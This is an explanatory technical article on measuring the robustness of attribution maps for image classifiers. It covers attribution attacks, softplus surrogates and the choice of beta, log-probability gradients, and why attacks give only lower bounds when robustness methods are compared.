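# Measuring the robustness of explanations: attack strength, gradient approximations and fair comparison

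## What attribution robustness is and what an attack measures

An attribution map, or attribution, gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much that feature contributed to the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image. Engineers use attributions to debug models and to check whether a classifier relies on an object or on its background. A doctor might use one to decide which part of a pathology slide to examine more closely.

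Attribution robustness is the stability of the attribution map under small changes to the input. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) state the usual requirement that a perturbation too small to affect the network's decision should not change the attribution much either. Two slides that look identical and receive the same diagnosis should have roughly the same explanation, but for many networks they do not. Researchers usually measure this problem with an attribution attack, which searches for a small input change that alters the map as much as possible while the prediction stays the same. They then report how much the map changed, and the reliability of that number depends on how good the search was.

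### Four ways to compute an attribution

A classifier turns an input vector $x$ into one raw score per class, the logit $S_c(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

An attribution can explain a class's logit or its probability. These are different quantities, because a class's probability can rise when only the logits of other classes fall. Many networks apply the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, to every intermediate value between layers. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into regions and each logit is a linear function within a region. The gradient of a logit is therefore constant within each region and jumps at the border between regions.

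The oldest of the four methods is the input gradient, or saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score:

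$$A_{\text{grad}}(x) = \nabla_x S_c(x).$$

They took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A pixel has a high value if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, $A_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \nabla_x S_c(x)$, where $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

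Both methods fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, so the input plainly matters, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because the function levels off at $x = 1$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the input:

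$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input is the crudest version of this calculation, with a single point and a baseline of zero.

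SmoothGrad addresses noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in a straight line from an image to a copy with a trace of Gaussian noise, too faint for a person to notice. The model classified every image on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives at a single pixel swung widely. A gradient that unstable, they argued, means less than a local average of gradients, so they averaged over $n$ noisy copies:

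$$A_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They judged the maps by eye, preferred a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that with unlimited samples the average is exactly the input gradient of a copy of the original model blurred with Gaussian noise.

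The one-ReLU function is simple enough to work out all four attributions by hand. The table uses a baseline of 0 and, for SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ with unlimited samples.

| Method | $x = 0.99$ | $x = 1.01$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

A step from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by only 0.01 but reduces the first two attributions to zero. The integrated gradients attribution hardly changes, largely because there is only one feature and completeness ties its score to the output. With thousands of pixels, completeness fixes only the total, so an attacker can redistribute attribution among the pixels without changing that total.

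### The attack as an optimisation problem

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit the first adversarial attack on explanations to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. In slightly adapted notation, the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues posed is

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le r, \quad \arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c S_c(x).$$

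Here $A$ is the attribution method, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $D$ is one of several possible measures of the distance between two maps. The perturbation radius $r$ is the greatest distance allowed between the original and perturbed inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues measured that distance in the maximum norm, so no single pixel could change by more than $r$. The last condition keeps the predicted class fixed, because a map should change when the decision does.

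Their algorithm starts at the original image. At each iteration, it computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the input, moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of that gradient's sign, and clips any pixel that has moved outside the radius. It returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept the original label. The map is already a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero almost everywhere because the logit is piecewise linear. The usual fix is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth activation, when computing the attack's gradient.

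Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 such steps on each of 512 ImageNet photographs, using the network SqueezeNet. One choice of $D$ lowered the scores of the $k$ most important pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The maps changed drastically, but the labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack of the methods in their main comparison.

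Two years later Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. They minimised

$$\|A(x+\delta) - A_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the vector of network outputs and $\gamma$ sets the price of disturbing it. A few thousand steps of gradient descent made the explanation of a dog picture resemble that of a cat picture. Across 100 images per explanation method, on the VGG-16 network, no classification changed, and the median shift in the output was around one thousandth. This is a stricter demand than an unchanged label, because the class probabilities have to stay nearly the same too. The more recent definition from Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*,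 follows the same pattern, with a maximum over the radius and a penalty on changes in the log-probabilities.

The input gradients at $x$ and $x+\delta$ each correctly describe the network's local sensitivity at that point. The two maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at the two neighbouring points. Ghorbani and colleagues reject the reading that these results prove the attribution methods are broken. A robustness score describes a model and an attribution method together, so changing either can change the score.

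### Curvature sets the scale of the change

How much a gradient can change over a short distance depends on the input Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the model output with respect to the input. To first order,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

$H$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of unit length with real eigenvalues $\xi_i$. Writing $\delta = \sum_i c_i v_i$ gives $\|H\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \xi_i^2 c_i^2$, which cannot exceed the largest $\xi_i^2$ times $\|\delta\|_2^2$. Hence the bound that Wang and colleagues prove:

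$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\lesssim\; r \,\max_i |\xi_i|.$$

An attacker comes closest to the bound by pointing $\delta$ along the Hessian eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue. The result applies to the plain input gradient, Euclidean distance and a twice-differentiable function, and it ignores how the Hessian changes farther from the input. It is uninformative for the logit of a ReLU network because the Hessian is zero inside each linear region. The formula therefore predicts no change, although the gradient jumps at the borders between regions.

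The same approximation helps explain why a deliberate attack changes an explanation so much more than random noise does. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the simplest non-linear model, $S(x) = q(w^\top x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. A perturbation $\delta$ produces a relative change of $w^\top\delta \cdot q''/q'$ in each entry of the gradient. Suppose $w$ has length one and $d$ entries of equal size. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, then $w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the signs are random, the typical size of $w^\top\delta$ is only $\epsilon$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. For the 32-by-32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset it is about 55, and Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet ones. The model is only a guide to scale, because its gradient always points along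 $w$, so a measure that normalises the maps first would show no change.

The worst-case change in an attribution is the largest that any permitted perturbation can cause, and the average-case change is the mean over randomly drawn ones. Testing with random noise estimates the average, which can be far smaller than the worst case.

### Methods that aim to keep attributions stable

Most methods for improving robustness change the model, usually by reducing its curvature. Some replace ReLU with a smooth activation such as softplus, whose gradient has no jumps. Curvature penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the Hessian; Wang and colleagues, for example, penalise an estimate of its largest eigenvalue. Attribution regularisation trains the model directly to give similar attributions for an input and its perturbed copies. Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed to raise the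 model's prediction error, and it also tends to flatten the function around the training data. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that a sufficiently large learning rate, in otherwise ordinary training, also leads to lower input curvature and steadier gradient maps.

Smoothed explanations keep the trained weights fixed and change how the attribution map is computed, for instance by averaging gradients as SmoothGrad does. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) also change the explanation method in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*. They bend the path of integrated gradients to follow a learned surface of realistic images and report much better resistance to targeted attacks.

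### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Write $D^*(x, r)$ for the true maximum in the optimisation problem above, the worst-case change. Suppose an attack returns a perturbation $\hat\delta$ that lies within the radius and keeps the predicted class. Then $\hat\delta$ is one of the candidates over which the maximum runs, so

$$D\big(A(x), A(x+\hat\delta)\big) \le D^*(x, r).$$

The lower bound is valid however the attacker found $\hat\delta$, whether by a random guess or a thousand-step search. The inequality also holds when both sides are averaged over a test set. However, both constraints must be checked, and both maps measured, on the model under evaluation. A perturbation that changes that model's prediction does not give a lower bound.

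An attack can therefore understate the worst-case change but never overstate it. The reported score equals $D^*$ minus a shortfall of unknown size, so a weaker attack makes the model look more robust. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random sign noise at a radius of 8 left less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in place on average, and their iterative attacks at the same radius did far more damage. The random-noise result alone would have given a true lower bound on the maximum change but a badly misleading estimate of it.

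For a single model this makes the score optimistic. In a comparison it can put the wrong method first. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shortfalls for two robustness methods, then

$$\hat D_A - \hat D_B = (D^*_A - D^*_B) - (s_A - s_B),$$

and the ranking is safe only if the shortfalls are nearly equal or small beside the true difference. There is little reason to expect them to be equal. Robustness methods work by altering the gradients that the attack climbs, so one fixed attack can be strong against one method and feeble against another.

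In this invented example, we attack two methods, A and B, at the same radius, first with a short attack and then with a long one. A higher score means a larger change in the map.

| Method | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 |

B looks more robust than A by a third under the short attack, but less robust under the long one. The short attack missed at least 0.05 of the change for A and at least 0.40 for B. This could happen if training with B flattened the function close to each image, so that the first steps gained almost nothing, but left a sharp ridge further out within the radius. Both of B's scores are correct lower bounds on the worst case, but it is a mistake to read 0.20 as an estimate of it.

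The long attack also leaves the ranking unsettled. It shows that the worst-case change is at least 0.60 for B and at least 0.35 for A, but a better search might find a change of 0.70 for A and reverse the order again. Proving that A is more robust than B would require a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on how far A's attributions can change within the radius, and that bound would have to be below 0.60.

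## Why attacks on ReLU networks replace the activation function

An attribution attack needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for the logits of a ReLU network. Attackers therefore usually compute the attack's gradient on a surrogate model, a smoothed copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU. The smoothness of the copy affects the strength of the attack. Papers differ on whether they compute the final score on the original network or on a smoothed one, and this choice also matters.

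### Following the gradient needs second derivatives

Let $x' = x + \delta$ be the current perturbed input, and measure the change in the input gradient by squared Euclidean distance. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x'} \big\|\nabla S_c(x') - \nabla S_c(x)\big\|_2^2 = 2\,H(x')\,\big(\nabla S_c(x') - \nabla S_c(x)\big).$$

Using a different distance changes the vector on the right, but the input Hessian $H$ still multiplies it. $H$ is zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network because the logits there equal $W^\top x + b$ with a constant $W$, as Wang and colleagues write out in an appendix.

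An attack that ignores this problem fails silently. Automatic differentiation returns a gradient of exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so no pixel changes. After 300 steps the distance between the maps is still zero, the same score a perfectly stable explanation would get. The output penalty in the targeted loss of Dombrowski and colleagues does not help, because it is at its minimum at the original image and its gradient there is also zero.

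The map does change, but only in jumps. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

At $x = (1, 0.9)$ both units are active and the gradient is $(1.41, 0)$. Across the line $x_2 = x_1$, which is only 0.07 away, the second unit is off and the gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$, a turn of 45 degrees. Yet every entry of the Hessian at $(1, 0.9)$ is zero.

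A proof can treat the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, a spike of zero width and unit area at the kink, $z = 0$. Integrating along a path then gives the correct total change in the explanation map and leads to a bound that depends only on the weights and the number of kinks the path crosses. The spike doesn't help an attacker, because an attack evaluates derivatives at individual points, which almost never fall exactly on a kink.

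The problem also affects other attribution methods. SmoothGrad with a finite number of samples is an average of piecewise constant maps, so its derivative is also zero almost everywhere. With integrated gradients, the computed gradient can be non-zero and wrong. Take the one-ReLU function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0. Its integrated-gradients score is 1 for every $x$ above 1, so the true slope of the score at $x = 2$ is zero. Software replaces the integral with a sum of gradients that are each 0 or 1. It treats these gradients as constants and differentiates only the factor $x$ in front, which gives a slope of about 0.5.

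All of this concerns logits. A map of log-probabilities has non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network.

### Attacking through a softplus surrogate

Softplus is a smooth stand-in for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Wang and colleagues print the formula without its logarithm, as $\beta^{-1}[1 + \exp(\beta x)]$, which grows exponentially. With $\beta = 10$ and an input of 1, softplus gives 1.000005 and the printed formula gives about 2,203. They adapted their attack from code that Ghorbani and colleagues released, so the error is probably in the text and not in the experiments, but implementing the formula as printed would give the wrong activation function.

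An attack with a softplus surrogate goes as follows.

1. Copy the trained network, weights included, and put softplus in place of every ReLU.
2. Compute the maps and their distance $D$ on the copy, and backpropagate to get the gradient of $D$ with respect to $x'$.
3. Move $x'$ along this gradient, bring it back inside the perturbation radius if necessary, and return to step 2.
4. Run the original ReLU network on $x'$. Check that the predicted class is unchanged, compute the map with the original activations, and measure its distance from the original network's map of $x$.

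The attacker can leave step 4 until the end of the search. Running it at every iteration takes more compute but lets the attacker keep the image that does the most damage to the real target.

The lower bound on the worst-case change depends entirely on step 4. With that step done, the bound holds however crude the surrogate is. A distance taken from step 2 is a lower bound on the surrogate's worst-case change, and it can be above or below the original network's worst case. Comparing the ReLU map of $x$ with the softplus map of $x'$ is worse still, because those maps differ even when the perturbation is zero.

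Ghorbani and colleagues used softplus only to calculate the gradient, and report that the resulting images are effective against the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested each manipulated image on the original network after the optimisation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes a similar method, which changes the derivative of ReLU during backpropagation. It replaces this derivative, a step from 0 to 1, with a function that follows the step closely but has a non-zero slope everywhere. The function contains a small constant, for example $10^{-4}$.

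The two-unit network shows how much step 4 can matter. Suppose an attacker starts at $(1, 0.9)$ and takes one signed step of size 0.1 to increase the second entry of the map. For three values of $\beta$, the table gives the attack gradient and the angle through which the step turns the map, measured on the network that supplied the gradient and on the original network.

| Source of gradient | Attack gradient | Turn on that network | Turn on the original |
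|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (−0.04, 0.21) | 2° | 45° |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (−1.11, 1.11) | 16° | 45° |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | (−0.04, 0.04) | 45° | 45° |

All three surrogates lead to the same perturbed input, $(0.9, 1.0)$, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. On the original network, that input turns the map by 45 degrees. Someone who measured the turn on the surrogate with $\beta = 1$ would report 2 degrees and conclude that the explanation is stable.

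### How beta changes the attack gradient

The first derivative of softplus is the sigmoid $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and the second derivative is

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \beta\, s\,(1 - s).$$

The table shows this at three distances from the kink. It also lists the largest gap between softplus and ReLU, which is $\log 2/\beta$ and occurs at $z = 0$.

| $\beta$ | Largest gap from ReLU | $z = 0$ | $z = 0.1$ | $z = 1$ |
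|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.0045 | $4 \times 10^{-42}$ |

The area under the second derivative is 1 for every $\beta$, since $s$ always rises from 0 to 1. Changing $\beta$ only spreads that rise over a wider or narrower range of $z$. A small $\beta$ gives the attack a usable gradient even far from a kink, but it is the gradient of a function that approximates the ReLU network poorly. When $\beta$ is large enough to make the approximation close, most units contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

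For a unit at a distance $z$ from its kink, the second derivative is largest when $\beta$ is about $1.54/|z|$, which is roughly 1.5 at a distance of 1 and 150 at a distance of 0.01. Units in a real network are at many different distances, so no single $\beta$ maximizes the second derivative for all of them.

The type of step also matters. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so in the example above it is as long with a gradient of 0.04 as with one of 1.11. A plain gradient step with a fixed learning rate would be about 26 times shorter with the smaller gradient. Even a signed step fails once the gradient rounds to zero. If the attacker starts at $(1, 0)$, where both units are 0.71 from their kinks, the surrogate with $\beta = 100$ has a gradient of about $10^{-29}$ in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, $s$ rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

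Errors at small $\beta$ build up with depth. Softplus lies above ReLU everywhere, so each layer adds to the error passed to the next. In a chain of $n$ softplus units with weights of 1 and no biases, an input of 0 gives an output of $\log(n + 1)/\beta$, whereas a chain of ReLUs gives 0. For 15 layers, the softplus output is 2.8 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.028 when $\beta = 100$. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this build-up as a serious problem for deep models and proposes a "centered" softplus with a normalising term to remove it.

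### Beta in practice

In the 2019 attacks, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ during the search. At step $t$ of $T$ they used

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

with $\beta_0 = 10$ and $\beta_e = 100$, so that $\beta$ was about 32 halfway through. The early steps then have a broad gradient to follow, and the later ones work on a function close to the target. For the network Densenet-121 they raised the range to 30–300, because at smaller values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map. That is what the drift would lead one to expect in a network with so many layers.

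They also measured how this schedule affected the attack. Increasing $\beta$ gave slightly better results for the error in both the image and the map, but they call the strategy inessential. This is some evidence that a long attack does not depend on the exact schedule. But these were targeted attacks, most of them at least 1,500 steps long, on networks with no special robustness training. A 50-step attack on a network trained to have stable gradients may be much more sensitive to the schedule.

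In their comparison, the softplus and ReLU gradient maps agree closely at large $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, the softplus gradient map looks more like the maps of other explanation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the layers by its own rules. Anyone who picks a surrogate can repeat this check on unperturbed images before attacking. It takes only a few backward passes.

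The check is necessary for each model, because the same $\beta$ does not mean the same amount of smoothing everywhere. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues derive the identity

$$\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta_1}(z) = \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta_2}\!\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\,z\right).$$

Changes to a network's weights and biases can therefore offset a change in $\beta$, leaving every output the same. How closely the surrogate matches the original network depends on $\beta$ relative to the typical size of $z$. Among their ReLU networks, strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the reported weight norm from 30.8 to 4.8. If the inputs to the activations shrink as well, a surrogate with $\beta = 10$ distorts the network with the smaller norm more. An evaluation that uses the same $\beta$ for every model may therefore attack some models through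 a much less accurate surrogate than others.

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) adds a training loss that aligns the input gradient with the image, and runs a three-step attack on that loss before each update. The method uses softplus with $\beta = 50$ for this loss and ordinary ReLUs for the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, the robustness of the trained model's attributions first rises with $\beta$ and then falls. The trade-off between a wrong function and a vanishing gradient would produce this pattern, but the experiment varies the training procedure, not the strength of the final test.

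### The bounds that make softplus a defence

Lowering $\beta$ also limits how fast a softplus network's gradient can change. In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues proved this for the normalised gradient map $h(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, where $g$ is the output for the predicted class. They considered two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same level surface, the set of inputs that share one value of $g$. Provided the gradient's length stays above some positive constant in the neighbourhood,

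$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature of the surface with the largest absolute value, $C$ depends on the weights, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. The choice of distance matters because two images that are very close in the ordinary sense can be far apart along a strongly curved surface, and the bound then permits a large change in the map.

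The 2020 paper removes the requirement that the output stay constant. It bounds the change in the unnormalised gradient by the length of any path between the inputs times the largest Hessian norm. Softplus's second derivative is never more than $\beta/4$, so for a fully connected network Dombrowski and colleagues obtain

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,K,$$

where $K$ is a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. With the weights held fixed, halving $\beta$ halves the bound.

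A single softplus unit with weight 1 shows when such a bound is tight. The largest possible change in its slope over a distance $r$ is $\tanh(\beta r/4)$, and the bound is $\beta r/4$. For $r = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, both are 0.025. For $\beta = 100$, the maximum is 0.99 and the bound is 2.5. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the bound diverges, but the slope cannot change by more than 1. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect stable maps at small $\beta$, but it is a poor estimate of how unstable a ReLU network is. The calculation also suggests that smoothing helps most when the perturbation is short compared with $1/\beta$.

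The 2020 experiments are broadly consistent with this. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different activations and added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 test images. They computed the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding noise, where 1 means an identical pattern. The results below are for one setting of weight decay, with the noise's standard deviation given as a fraction of the input range.

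| Activation | Accuracy (%) | Correlation, noise 0.005 | Correlation, noise 0.025 | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.6 | 0.84 | 0.45 | – |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 88.8 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 88.8 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 86.8 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 0.5$ | 85.4 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 16.8 |

Reducing $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5, a factor of 20, reduces the Hessian norm by a factor of only 5.5, so the measured curvature falls much more slowly than the bound. In networks without weight decay, switching from ReLU to $\beta = 10$ raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 under the smallest noise but only from 0.32 to 0.34 under the largest. The paper calls the noisy inputs adversarially perturbed, but they were not found by a search, so the correlations describe average-case change and give no direct evidence about a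 deliberate attack.

### One replacement with two purposes

Softplus can also serve as a defence without retraining, a method Dombrowski and colleagues call $\beta$-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the user sees an explanation map from a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1. For a network with a single ReLU, they prove that this map equals SmoothGrad's with unlimited samples and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. The softplus map needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

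When they lowered $\beta$ on images they had already manipulated, the original explanation came back. This is a weak test, because the attack had targeted the unsmoothed map. They then attacked the smoothed maps directly, at $\beta = 0.8$, and found them considerably harder to manipulate. However, these attacks generally ran for fewer steps. Five of the six attacks on ordinary maps ran for 1,500 steps and one for 500, while against the smoothed maps one ran for 1,500, four for 500 and one for 200. A smoother objective may need fewer steps, so this difference does not overturn the result, but it leaves the size of the advantage uncertain.

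The same paper uses softplus both to attack explanations and to protect them. The attack uses a large $\beta$ so that the softplus copy resembles the original network, and only the original is scored. For the defence, $\beta$ is small enough to make the copy differ from the original, and the score is based on the copy's map. Zaher and colleagues, summarising the paper, describe the targeted attack and then the swap to softplus "at the time of generating attributions" as a remedy. A reader who knows only that summary could easily mistake softplus maps for the standard way to evaluate a ReLU network.

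A drawback of $\beta$-smoothing is that the explanation describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. The two functions can differ greatly. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 outright, its accuracy fell to chance.

A third arrangement is to train with softplus from the start. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023) replace every ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 3$ to make the Hessian non-zero and the model's geometry smoother. Their networks use the same activation for training, classification and explanation maps, so attacking and scoring the softplus network is valid.

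| Use of softplus | Values of $\beta$ | Network to score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack gradient only (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) | 10 to 100; 30 to 300 for Densenet-121 | Original ReLU network |
| Smoothed explanation (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) | About 1; 0.8 when attacked | Softplus copy for the map, ReLU network for the prediction |
| Training and everything after (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2020; Joo and colleagues) | 0.5 to 10; 3 | Trained softplus network |

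Scores from different rows are not comparable. The baseline of Joo and colleagues, trained with only the usual classification loss, also has softplus activations, so it already has whatever stability $\beta = 3$ provides. Their reported gains are in addition to that stability. Comparing their baseline with an ordinary ReLU network from another paper would mistake an effect of the activation for an effect of the training method.

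Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid replacing activations at evaluation. They argue that this makes the protocol simpler, easier to reproduce, and closer to how people deploy models. They name the 2019 work of Dombrowski and colleagues among the papers that make the swap. The concern about deployment is a strong objection to any score measured on a softplus copy, because users never run that copy. It is a much weaker objection to an attack that uses the copy to find a perturbation and then measures the result on the original, deployed network. Such an attack still adds a setting, $\beta$, and a poor choice of it could make the attack weak.

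## Other sources of an attack gradient: log-probabilities, finite differences and sampling

A softplus surrogate gives the attack a gradient, but someone has to choose $\beta$. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid that choice by changing what the attribution explains. In place of the logit of the predicted class $i$, they differentiate its log-probability:

$$\log p_i = S_i - \log\sum_j e^{S_j}.$$

The softmax function is curved and supplies the second derivatives that the logits lack, so the attack can run on the original ReLU network. This simplifies the protocol, but they also have a theoretical reason for explaining log-probabilities. Classifier training usually minimises $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, and the theory of how training shapes curvature concerns that loss. Explaining the same quantity lets them apply the theory to attributions. They acknowledge that explainability research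 more often uses logits.

### The Hessian of a log-probability

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived these second derivatives exactly, and Wang and colleagues go through the steps in an appendix. Inside one linear region the logits are $W^\top x + b$, where column $w_k$ of $W$ is the gradient of logit $k$. The chain rule gives

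$$\nabla_x(-\log p_i) = W(p - e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for class $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Only $p$ still depends on $x$. The derivative of the softmax with respect to the logits is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and the derivative of the logits with respect to the input is $W^\top$. Hence

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top.$$

The Hessian of $\log p_i$ is the same with the opposite sign. (The main text of Wang and colleagues prints $p^\top p$, a single number, where the matrix $pp^\top$ belongs. Their appendix has it right.)

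With $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$, the formula becomes $\sum_k p_k (w_k - \bar w)(w_k - \bar w)^\top$, the probability-weighted covariance matrix of the class gradients. It has no negative eigenvalues, and it is large only if classes with appreciable probability have very different gradients.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $H$ has 150,528 rows and would fill about 91 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Singla and colleagues factor the small matrix in the middle of the formula, which has one row per class, and obtain the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in about 4.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues use the formula in their training penalty but still use a smoothed activation for their attack.

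### Where the log-probability gradient gives no signal

Mehrpanah and colleagues do not work out how much of the possible change this gradient can lead an attack to. The derivation that follows is not theirs, but it needs only the formulas above. Within one linear region,

$$\nabla \log p_i = w_i - \sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_{k \ne i} p_k\,(w_i - w_k).$$

With two classes this is $(1 - p_1)(w_1 - w_2)$. A perturbation can change the factor $1 - p_1$, and so the length of the map, but not its direction. Mehrpanah and colleagues divide each map by its length before comparing, because software usually normalises maps before displaying them. The normalised map is constant throughout the region, so it again gives the attack no gradient, even though the Hessian is not zero. The only term left in their objective is the small penalty on changes in the log-probabilities, which pulls the search back towards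 the original image. For a ReLU network that sorts slides into diseased and healthy, this attack would fail without warning, as an attack on the logits would.

With more classes, let $\alpha_k = p_k/(1 - p_i)$ be class $k$'s share of the probability that the predicted class leaves over. Then

$$\nabla \log p_i = (1 - p_i)\Big(w_i - \sum_{k \ne i} \alpha_k w_k\Big).$$

Inside a region, the direction of the map changes only when the runner-up classes' shares change, which gives the attack some signal. But the derivation treats every $w_k$ as a constant, although the $w_k$ jump when the input crosses into another region. The log-probability gradient contains no information about those jumps, which a softplus surrogate smooths out.

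Suppose there are three classes, with $w_1 - w_2 = (1, 0)$ and $w_1 - w_3 = (0, 1)$, and classes 2 and 3 are equally likely. The table shows the effect of moving the input by 0.1 in the direction that most favours class 2 over class 3.

| $p_1$ | $p_1(1 - p_1)$ | Change in the raw map | Turn of the normalised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 4.0° |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 4.0° |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 4.0° |

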